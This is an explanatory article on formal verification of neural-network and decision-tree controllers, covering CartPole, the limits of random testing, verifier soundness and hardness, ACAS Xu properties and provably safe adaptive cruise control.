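# Formal verification of learned controllers: proving safety, finding failures and mapping where they occur

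## Learned controllers and why testing misses their failures

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical or simulated system and gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. Researchers have trained such controllers to drive simulated cars, keep humanoid robots on their feet, regulate heating and cooling in buildings and steer aircraft away from collisions. Most are neural networks, and some are decision trees. People usually judge a controller by running it many times and counting how often something goes wrong. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to examine every situation in a given set at once, and it can either prove that the controller never breaks a stated safety rule or find a situation in which it does.

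### The control loop

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that specifies its condition at one moment. An *action* is something the controller can do at that moment, and the *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The *controller*, usually called a policy in machine learning, is the function that maps states to actions. (Some controllers receive only an observation, such as sensor readings, instead of the full state.) If π is the controller and f is the dynamics, one step takes the state s to f(s, π(s)).

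CartPole, a small balancing task that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983, has all of these parts and appears throughout the research on verified controllers. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The dynamics are the equations of motion of the cart and pole. In the standard software version, which the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents, each attempt, or episode, begins with all four state variables set to random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends in failure if the pole tips more than 12 degrees from upright or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps, or 200 in an older version.

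Each push changes the state, and the new state determines the next push, so the controller and the dynamics form a closed loop. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, divide verification methods into those that check the learned component by itself, one decision at a time (open loop), and those that check it together with the physics (closed loop). The closed loop is harder to verify because, as Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a network's outputs influence its own inputs at the next step, so any imprecision in the analysis of those outputs compounds over time. In CartPole, no single push counts as a failure. The pole falls after a series of pushes that may each be sensible alone, and the fall may come dozens of steps after the decision that made it unavoidable.

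### Networks and trees

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes ReLU as the most common choice today. For CartPole, the network takes in the four state variables and typically outputs one score for each possible push, and the cart receives the push with the higher score.

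Verification can exploit the structure of ReLU networks. Call a unit active when its output is positive. An active unit passes on its weighted sum and an inactive one outputs zero, so once we know which units are active for a given state x, the whole network reduces to the formula Tx + t, with a fixed matrix T and a fixed vector t. The same formula holds for every other state that activates the same units. Those states form a region with flat sides, and crossing a side switches some unit on or off, which changes the formula. The network is therefore piecewise linear.

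How many pieces can there be? Huchette and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and four units:

- f₁ = max(0, 4x)
- f₂ = max(0, 8x − 2)
- f₃ = max(0, 6.5x − 3.25)
- f₄ = max(0, 12.5x − 11.25)

The layer combines them as F = f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄. As x grows, F rises from 0 to 1 (at x = 0.25), falls to 0 (at 0.5), rises to 1 again (at 0.9) and returns to 0 at x = 1, which makes four pieces. If a second layer of the same design takes F as its input, it produces a full zigzag on each of these pieces, because F covers the whole range from 0 to 1 on each one. Two layers therefore give 16 pieces, and L layers give 4^L. Ten layers, with forty units in total, give more than a million. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum number of pieces also grows exponentially with depth for networks with several inputs.

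Trained networks have far fewer pieces than this maximum. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added slight random noise to the weights of a similar sawtooth network, and most of its pieces vanished. They also proved that the average number of pieces along a line through a randomly initialised network's input space grows only in proportion to the number of units, and training changed this little in their experiments with image classifiers. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained controller networks of 32 to 192 units on four simulated movement tasks and found roughly the same proportionality along the paths the controllers followed.

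That is only partly reassuring, because a line has one dimension and CartPole's state space has four. A single layer of 64 units with four inputs can divide the state space into up to 679,121 regions, according to a formula in Huchette and colleagues' survey. That is far fewer than the 2^64 ways to switch 64 units on and off, but still too many to inspect by hand.

A decision-tree controller is much easier to analyze. It is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that each compare one state variable with a threshold, and every sequence of answers ends at a leaf that holds an action. For example, a toy tree for CartPole might first check whether the pole's angle is below 0.02 radians and, if it is, whether the angular velocity is below 0.3. The controller pushes the cart left if both are below their thresholds and right if only the angle is. The leaf for that push to the right covers exactly the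 states with an angle below 0.02 and an angular velocity of at least 0.3, whatever the cart's position and velocity. These states form an axis-aligned box in the four-dimensional state space, and the controller takes the same action everywhere inside it.

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024), a paper on heating and cooling control, finds each leaf's box by collecting the conditions along the one path from the top of the tree to that leaf. Each leaf has one box, so the boxes are few. For example, the CartPole trees that König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained in *VESPA* have depth 7 and therefore at most 2^7 = 128 leaves.

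But trees are hard to train. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) got around this by training a network first and then fitting a tree to imitate it, so they only had to verify the tree. Later methods, including the one König and colleagues used, train the tree directly.

### What training optimises

Both kinds of controller are usually trained by reinforcement learning, without anyone supplying the correct action for each state. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) explains that the environment returns a numerical reward for each action, and training seeks the highest possible total over an episode. In outline, the training program runs the current controller from random starts and records the states, actions and rewards. It then adjusts the controller's parameters to make actions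 with good outcomes more likely, and repeats this over millions of steps. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, so a perfect 500-step episode scores 500.

Training optimizes the average score over episodes, so a start that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has one hundred-thousandth of the weight. Suppose a CartPole controller balances the pole for all 500 steps from every start except one this rare, where it drops the pole after 100 steps. Its average score is 499.996. The 0.004 shortfall gives training almost no signal for correcting the failure, and an evaluation that rounds to one decimal place will report a perfect score. This happens even though CartPole's reward directly measures how long the pole stays up.

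Reward doesn't help much in finding the bad starting state either. Lin and colleagues point out that all successful CartPole tests return the same reward, so a run that nearly failed scores the same as one that was never in danger.

### How often random tests miss a failure

Suppose each random test independently exposes a failure with probability p. The probability that all N tests pass, and the tester misses the problem, is then (1 − p)^N.

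Realistic values of p can be very small. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a controller to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one in 110,000 episodes. One of the CartPole trees that König and colleagues examined failed from 12 of 100 million random starts. The table adds a much less reliable controller for comparison.

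| Failure probability p | All of 1,000 tests pass | All of 100,000 pass | All of 1,000,000 pass | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | practically 0 | practically 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 110,000 (humanoid) | 99.1% | 40.3% | 0.01% | about 330,000 |
| 12 in 100 million (CartPole tree) | 99.99% | 98.8% | 88.7% | about 25 million |

A thousand tests would probably reveal a failure in the first controller but almost certainly none in the other two. To be fairly sure of seeing the humanoid fall even once, a tester needs to run more episodes than its entire training took.

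The last column is roughly 3/p. Conversely, N tests without a failure support only the claim that p is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that thinks the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying.

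A failure from 12 starts in 100 million may hardly matter for a single machine that starts a few times a day, but a fleet that runs a million episodes a day would encounter it about once every eight days. The value of p also depends on the distribution of starts as well as on the controller. I think this is the more serious difficulty, and most testers could easily overlook it.

If wear, weather or a new user makes the starting conditions that lead to failure more common, the failure rate rises even though the controller has not changed. Smarter searches can find failures in far fewer runs than random testing, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

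### Reasoning over whole sets

Formal verification checks whole sets of inputs instead of individual runs. Suppose the zigzag function F from above must never exceed 2 for any x between 0 and 1. A tester would evaluate F at many values of x, whereas a verifier can bound F over the whole interval. There, f₁ lies between 0 and 4, f₂ between 0 and 6, f₃ between 0 and 3.25, and f₄ between 0 and 1.25. So F = f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ must lie between −7.25 and 7.25 for every x in the interval.

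The result is too loose to show whether the rule holds. F actually ranges from 0 to 1, but the calculation treats the four units as if each could reach its extreme value independently, when all of them depend on the same x. A more careful method handles the four linear pieces one at a time. F is a straight line on each piece, so its values at the two ends give its exact range there. Together, these ranges show that F stays between 0 and 1, which proves the rule. This takes one calculation per piece, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

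A verifier is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe controller safe. Both methods are sound because the range they compute always contains the true one. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict. The piece-by-piece method is complete, but the interval method is not, because it leaves a true rule unproven. Random testing that declares a controller safe after N clean runs is neither sound nor complete, because those runs can miss a failure.

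A *counterexample* is a specific input or run that breaks the rule. For the stricter rule "F never exceeds 0.8", x = 0.25 is a counterexample, which anyone can check by calculating that F(0.25) = 1.

Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed, so Everett lists three possible answers to a verification question, which are yes, no and unsure. The tree verifier of König and colleagues is also incomplete. Its "safe" verdict is always a proof, but its "unsafe" verdict may come from loose bounds rather than a real failure. Speed matters because exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2026), so no known method is fast on every network. A common compromise is to start with loose bounds and split the input set into smaller parts wherever those bounds are inconclusive. In CartPole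 the input set is the whole box of start states. A closed-loop proof has to track that box through hundreds of steps, and the looseness of each step carries into the next.

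## Proving safety, finding one failure, mapping all failures

When a verifier splits an input set into smaller parts, it can prove some parts safe, prove that others fail, and run out of time on the rest. One failing input is enough to reject a controller, but approving it requires a proof that every part is safe. A map of where the controller fails makes it easier to repair.

### Four aims

Let X be the set of admissible inputs, f the controller and Y the set of unsafe outputs. The inputs that break the rule form the set

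F = {x in X : f(x) is in Y}.

A verification can have four aims, all of which concern F:

- A proof shows that F is empty.
- Falsification finds one member of F.
- Mapping computes F itself, or sets that enclose it.
- Measurement computes the share of X that F takes up.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls this share the violation rate and calculates it by counting inputs, which is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. For continuous inputs, the equivalent is the volume of F divided by the volume of X. A rate of zero by volume does not quite prove safety, because a single failing point has no volume.

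The same definitions apply to the closed loop, where x is a start state, f(x) is the trajectory from x over a fixed horizon, and Y contains the trajectories that break the rule. F is then the set of start states that lead to a failure.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues gives a simple open-loop example. A robot's controller reads distance sensors and outputs three scores, y₀ for driving forward, y₁ for turning left and y₂ for turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must not drive forward. X contains all sensor readings within a noise margin of the reading for that situation, and Y is the unsafe condition y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂). The survey mistakenly prints Y as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which is the safe outcome. This reverses the result, because a solver would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turns away.

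The solvers' terms can also be confusing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that most verifiers search for an input that breaks the rule. "SAT" (satisfiable) therefore means the solver found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means none exists, so the controller is safe.

Researchers who test whole systems by simulation divide the work differently. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two tasks need a probability distribution over X, which neither a proof nor a single counterexample requires.

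### What each kind of evidence shows

Let R be the set of outputs that a verifier computes for X. Like the interval bound on the zigzag function, R contains every true output and possibly some that never occur. If R and Y don't overlap, no input in X fails. If R lies inside Y, every input in X fails. If R is only partly inside Y, the test is undecided, because the outputs inside Y may all be ones that never occur.

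The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation as occurring only when R lies inside Y. This would miss most unsafe controllers, since a controller usually fails on only some of its inputs. The definition would have this problem even if R were exact.

A single simulation run that breaks the rule proves that F is not empty, but a run that follows it proves nothing about any other input.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
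| --- | --- | --- |
| R and Y are disjoint | No input in X fails | Inputs outside X |
| R lies inside Y | Every input in X fails | Inputs outside X |
| R lies partly inside Y | Nothing | Whether any input fails |
| One simulated violation | At least one input fails | How many others fail, and where |
| One clean simulation | This input passes | All other inputs |
| Many clean random simulations | An upper bound on the failure probability, at a chosen confidence | Whether F is empty, and the failure probability under other conditions |

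All of these results depend on the model of the system. A flaw in the simulator or the equations of motion can invalidate proofs and counterexamples alike.

### Splitting and bounding by hand

Suppose a controller has one input x between 0 and 1 and a single unit, f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.9), and any output above 0.05 is unsafe. The output stays at 0 until x reaches 0.9 and then rises to 0.1 at x = 1. It passes 0.05 at x = 0.95, so the true failure region is (0.95, 1], and the violation rate is 5%.

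A verifier that doesn't know this starts by bounding the output over the whole interval. The lowest value is 0 and the highest is 0.1, which straddles the limit of 0.05, so the test is undecided. The verifier then cuts the interval in half, bounds the output on each half, and keeps cutting whichever piece remains undecided. After five cuts it has these pieces:

| Piece | Output range | Verdict | Share of X |
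| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | safe | 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | safe | 25% |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0 | safe | 12.5% |
| 0.875 to 0.9375 | 0 to 0.0375 | safe | 6.25% |
| 0.9375 to 0.96875 | 0.0375 to 0.06875 | undecided | 3.125% |
| 0.96875 to 1 | 0.06875 to 0.1 | every input fails | 3.125% |

The verifier has proved 93.75% of the inputs safe and 3.125% unsafe, leaving 3.125% undecided. The violation rate is therefore between 3.125% and 6.25%.

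The piece from 0.96875 to 1 is a *failure region*, in which every input breaks the rule. The piece from 0.9375 to 0.96875 is an *unproven region*, where the proof did not succeed. Here 60% of the unproven region fails and 40% is safe, but the bounds alone are not enough to determine this. An unproven region can also be entirely safe if the verifier's bounds are loose enough.

Some papers call both unproven regions and failure regions "unsafe". The regions that König and colleagues extract from a failed proof are unproven regions. On MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they found a real failure in 98.6% of the unproven start regions. This is strong evidence that their bounds were tight on this task. But it doesn't show that these are failure regions, because one failing start in a region is little evidence that the other starts in it also fail.

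Each further cut halves the undecided piece but never removes it, because the boundary lies at 0.95 and repeated halving never produces a cut exactly there. The verifier can do better by splitting on the state of the unit instead of the input. If the unit is inactive, x is at most 0.9 and the output is 0, which is safe. If it is active, the output is x − 0.9, which exceeds 0.05 exactly when x exceeds 0.95. These two cases give the exact answer, but every additional unit can double the number of cases.

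Falsification needs none of this, since evaluating f at x = 1 gives 0.1, which shows that the controller is unsafe. Even random testing would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within 59 tries.

Mapping takes the most computation, especially when there are more input dimensions. In one dimension, the boundary between safe and failing inputs passes through a single piece. If X has four dimensions, as in CartPole, and the verifier cuts each axis into 32 equal parts, there are about a million boxes. A boundary that runs across X, separating one face from the opposite one, passes through at least 32³ = 32,768 of them. All of those boxes stay undecided until the verifier cuts them further.

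### How hard the basic problem is

The basic open-loop problem is to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

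Katz and colleagues published the first proof in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves. One half has to show that solutions can be checked quickly. The original proof did not rule out that a failing input, which seems the obvious thing to check, might have real-number coordinates that need an enormous number of digits.

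Sälzer and Lange used the list of active units instead. Fixing the list makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly find a failing input with that list or show that there is none. It follows that if any failing input exists, one with reasonably few digits exists, and that verification is fast for networks with a bounded number of units. But n units have up to 2ⁿ such lists, and the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case.

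The other half of the proof has to show that verification is at least as hard as a problem already known to be NP-complete. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a neat way to turn such a list into a network with four units per clause. For the clause "A or B or C", with inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, the network computes

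⅔ · [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and ⅓ if one, two or three of them are 1. Soltanalian proved that values between 0 and 1 never raise the total. With m clauses, the output can therefore reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast verifier that could determine whether the output ever reaches m/3 would solve 3-SAT.

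This network has only one hidden layer, so the problem can be hard even for shallow networks. Adding noise to the weights might make it easy, since slight noise removed most pieces of Hanin and Rolnick's sawtooth network, and these networks look just as contrived. Soltanalian tested this idea mathematically by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant.

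The argument starts from lists of clauses in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. The gap between their outputs and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m, but at this noise level the gap stays larger. The noise changes the correct verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). So, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks and does not establish how hard typical trained controllers are to verify.

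NP-completeness does not imply that exact verification must take exponential time. Such claims usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

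A verifier can go through all the linear pieces of a network one at a time, which takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and n units in each hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) called this method "essentially optimal" under the hypothesis. The claim no longer has that support, although it may still be true. The paper's proof that the problem is NP-hard still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

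The work also grows quickly with depth under this formula. With four inputs and 64 units per hidden layer, adding a second hidden layer raises the result from about 17 million to about 280 trillion.

The refutation has no practical effect on verifiers for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, which practical 3-SAT solvers and the network verifier NeuralSAT use to avoid repeating failed combinations.

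### What to ask for

Researchers disagree about which of the four aims matters most. König and colleagues argue that deploying a learned controller in a safety-critical setting requires a formal proof, and that no probabilistic guarantee is enough. The best argument for this view is that failure rates depend on the conditions of use. The one-unit controller above never fails if its inputs stay below 0.9 and always fails if they stay near 0.97, whereas a proof over X holds regardless of how often each input occurs.

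Marzari and colleagues argued in 2023 that a yes-or-no verdict is "not informative enough" for choosing between controllers, improving their training or overriding their unsafe actions. A controller that fails on 0.01% of its inputs gets the same verdict as one that fails on half of them. In a 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues add that the failures of learned controllers often form structured regions, so a map of those regions can show where to add training data.

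Like Marzari and colleagues, König and colleagues complain that a verdict of "unsafe" with no further detail leaves a developer with little to do except train another controller and hope it is safe. König and colleagues' method feeds the unproven regions back into training. Marzari and colleagues, in turn, accept that a proof of safety needs no further investigation. The two groups disagree about what to do when nobody can obtain a proof.

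König and colleagues' verifier ran out of memory before it could prove any CartPole tree safe for 200 steps, so requiring a proof by their standard would currently rule out all of their controllers for a toy task. But I don't think a low violation rate can replace the proof in a high-risk use, because the small share of inputs that fail may be the ones that occur. A better fallback is to allow the controller to act only where the proof succeeded, which requires both a proof and a map.

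The most useful result also depends on who needs it. A developer needs real failures, because a counterexample can be replayed and debugged, while a region may remain unproven only because the bounds are loose. For the one-unit controller, the developer should begin with inputs above 0.96875, which certainly fail. Later, the developer can use the violation rate to compare successive versions.

A certifier can reject the controller because of a single counterexample. To approve it, the certifier needs a proof and an exact statement of X, Y and the model. An undecided piece of X counts against approval, whatever the reason it is undecided. If the proof covers only part of X, the certifier can limit the approval to that part.

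The operator needs to know whether the current input lies in a region that is proved safe. For the one-unit controller, that means keeping the input at or below 0.9375. This excludes inputs between 0.9375 and 0.95, which are safe, although the operator can't know that. A list of known failures would be much less useful to the operator because it can be incomplete. The operator therefore wants a set that contains all failures, while the developer wants one that contains only failures.

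Once the aim is clear, it narrows the choice of method. The survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies methods by whether they give a formal or a probabilistic result, whether they check one decision or many steps, and how strong their guarantee is. It matches them to needs roughly as follows:

| Need | Suggested methods |
| --- | --- |
| Safety of single decisions across a range of states | Over-approximating the set of outputs |
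| Concrete failures for debugging | Solvers that search for a violating input |
| Many repeated checks, or many input dimensions | Linear bounds and probabilistic methods |
| Location and size of the failure regions | Methods that enumerate failing inputs |
| Safety over long runs | Multi-step analysis, or safety certificates from control theory |

The last row, which includes CartPole, has the fewest tools. Only three of the methods in the survey's overview analyze more than one step, and the survey found no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

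## Writing down the property and the model

Before a verifier can check a closed-loop rule such as "the car never hits the one in front", someone has to specify the start states, the forbidden outcome, the horizon (the number of steps or length of time the rule covers), the dynamics, and the disturbances (anything affecting the system that the controller doesn't choose). Changing any one of these can change whether the same controller passes.

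### How each choice changes the verdict

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. Suppose the front car drives at a steady 10 m/s and the controlled car follows at 30 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 20 meters every second. Full braking slows the controlled car by 5 m/s each second. If the closing speed is w and the car brakes with deceleration B, the gap shrinks by w²/(2B) before the two speeds match, which here is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters.

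A simple controller holds its speed while the gap is above 50 meters and brakes fully at 50 meters or less. Whenever the gap starts between 50 and 100 meters, it stops shrinking at 10 meters, so the cars never collide. The table changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Changed version | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start states | The gap may start at 30 m | Unsafe | Full braking needs 40 m |
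| Forbidden outcome | Any gap below 15 m | Unsafe | The gap falls to 10 m |
| Dynamics | Brakes manage only 3 m/s² | Unsafe | Full braking now needs 67 m |
| Dynamics | The controller decides once a second | Unsafe | The gap can shrink to almost 30 m before braking starts |
| Disturbances | The front car may brake to a standstill at 5 m/s² | Unsafe | The rear car needs 90 m to stop and the front car 10 m, so the gap must be at least 80 m |

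Shortening the horizon, by contrast, hides failures. If the controller waited until the gap was 30 meters to brake, a run that started at 100 meters would end in a crash after 5.5 seconds. A 5-second check would miss the crash, even though it became unavoidable after 3 seconds, when the gap fell below 40 meters.

The rule also doesn't require the car to get anywhere. Once the gap stops shrinking, the original controller keeps braking and leaves the car stopped on the road, which counts as safe. Ruling this out requires a second property, which specifies something that must eventually happen.

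### ACAS Xu and single decisions

Many verification papers avoid most of these choices by checking one decision at a time, which needs no model of the physics. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table that took more than 2 GB of memory, then explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

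Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

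The property φ₂ (phi-2) concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (about 10.6 miles) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest (worst) score.

Marzari and colleagues reported in 2023 that 34 of the 45 networks violate φ₂. Katz and colleagues had checked only the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and found violations in 35. The two counts can't both be right if they refer to the same networks and property. Rounding may explain the difference, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee of soundness.

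Either way, these violations turned out not to matter. Katz and colleagues note that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, and that this was later judged acceptable even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had answered correctly, but the property forbade something the system was allowed to do.

φ₃ (phi-3) covers a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and flying toward the system's own aircraft. Both aircraft are fast, at 960 feet per second or more for the intruder and 980 or more for the other. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the network has to advise some turn.

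Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for all 42 networks they tested. They left out three, which apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some networks violate φ₃, presumably these three. In the situations these three cover, "clear of conflict" can be the right advice, because the aircraft will have passed each other long before they reach the same height.

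Proving φ₃ does not show that the aircraft stay apart. They approach each other at no less than 1,940 feet per second, so they cover 1,800 feet in at most 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by about 22 feet, which is less than the wingspan of most light aircraft. A network can also satisfy φ₃ by advising a turn in either direction, including toward the intruder. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on much earlier advisories and on how each one affects the next. Katz and colleagues left that question open, and later closed-loop analyses found encounters in which these networks fail to prevent a collision.

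### A single-decision property that implies lasting safety

A property of single decisions can still guarantee safety for unlimited time if someone derives it from a proof about the closed loop. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a toy car on a line. The car starts at a positive position p and must stay at positive positions. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and decides again at least every T seconds. If every decision made at a positive position satisfies

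p + Tv > 0,

the car is still at a positive position when the next decision is due. The same reasoning then applies again, however long the trip lasts. A verifier only has to check that the network never picks a v that breaks this inequality when p is positive.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that applies this reasoning to more realistic systems. For adaptive cruise control, let p be the gap to the car in front, w the closing speed and u the acceleration the controller sets. The car in front keeps a constant speed, u lies between −B (full braking) and A, and the controller updates u at least once every T seconds.

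The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies all the actions a controller may take in each state. The method also requires an existing proof that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe. Teuber and colleagues proved this with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

That proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that remains true once it is true. Here it is

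p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B).

The second part means that full braking can still prevent a crash.

The next ingredient is the *monitor*, a formula that checks whether a particular action lies within the envelope. KeYmaera's companion technique, ModelPlex, derives it from the envelope. Full braking always passes. Any other action u passes if full braking would still be enough after another T seconds:

p − Tw − ½T²u > (w + Tu)²/(2B).

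A further condition covers the case where the gap stops shrinking partway through the interval, because the gap is then smallest before the interval ends.

With the numbers from the earlier example and T = 0.1 seconds, the car is allowed to hold its speed at a gap of 50 meters, because the gap after 0.1 seconds is 48 meters and braking needs 40. It is not allowed to hold its speed at 41 meters, because the gap would shrink to 39.

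The verifier now checks, in a single query, whether there is a gap p and a closing speed w for which the invariant holds but the network's action violates the monitor. This query is open-loop, so the verifier never has to simulate the car's motion.

According to the main theorem, if a sound verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network. The proof is by induction over decisions. Every permitted start state satisfies the invariant. In any state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action passes the monitor, so the envelope also allows it. The envelope's safety proof shows that this action avoids a crash and keeps the invariant true until the next decision, where the argument repeats.

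The query contains w², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. So Teuber and colleagues added a procedure, Mosaic, that splits such queries into linear ones without losing completeness.

Using the method, they found that a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. After two rounds of retraining on the failing regions, they proved the network safe for unlimited time, except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where a backup controller has to brake. The proof took 124 seconds.

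For comparison, they ran four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the same states. The best tool took 711 seconds to prove that the system stays safe for 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no verdict. The comparison somewhat favors VerSAILLE, because its 124 seconds don't include finding and proving the envelope. But developers need to do that only once, since they can reuse the proven envelope each time they retrain the network.

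The model is less realistic than the method. Teuber and colleagues set both A and B to 100. If the units are meters and seconds, the car brakes at about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

A "satisfiable" answer shows that the network leaves the envelope in some state. The controller may still be safe, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the network may never reach that state. The envelope can also demand too much precision. When p equals w²/(2B), only full braking keeps the invariant true, so the slightest error in the brake command breaks it. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) found that an existing cruise-control envelope was not robust to errors in the controller's output, and modified it to tolerate errors up to a fixed bound.

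### What the surroundings may do

The cruise-control proof holds only if the front car never changes its speed. Prebet and colleagues dropped this assumption in a study of highway driving, where the front car may brake or accelerate at any moment. Their invariant compares where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as possible and the controller's car had the weakest brakes the specification allows.

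The network was trained in highway-env, a driving simulator in which front cars seldom brake hard. The verifier found nearly 15,000 regions with violations. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. In a separate test with 1,000 starts from which a crash was still avoidable, the network's car crashed 996 times when its brakes were weak and the front car braked hard.

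Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with front cars that often braked. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with violations, and these led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The test runs were therefore weak evidence of safety, probably because their random starts covered only a small part of the permitted set. The totals for the two networks aren't comparable, because the second check also allowed for more cars on the road.

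The choice of dynamics also produced some false alarms. In 221 of the second network's simulations, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps. In almost all of these cases, however, the network's own driving still caused a crash.

An assumption about disturbances can also be too pessimistic. In lane keeping, the controller steers and the curvature of the road is the disturbance. A cautious model lets the curvature take any value within its limits at every step, including bends that are impossible on the road ahead. A suitable steering angle can then count as unsafe because one of these bends would push the car out of its lane at the next step.

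A real car can sense some of the road ahead, and control theorists call this knowledge *preview*. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) compares two simulated runs with the same start and the same road. A supervisor that restricted the car to safe steering kept it in its lane with five steps of preview, but without preview the car left the lane at the second step.

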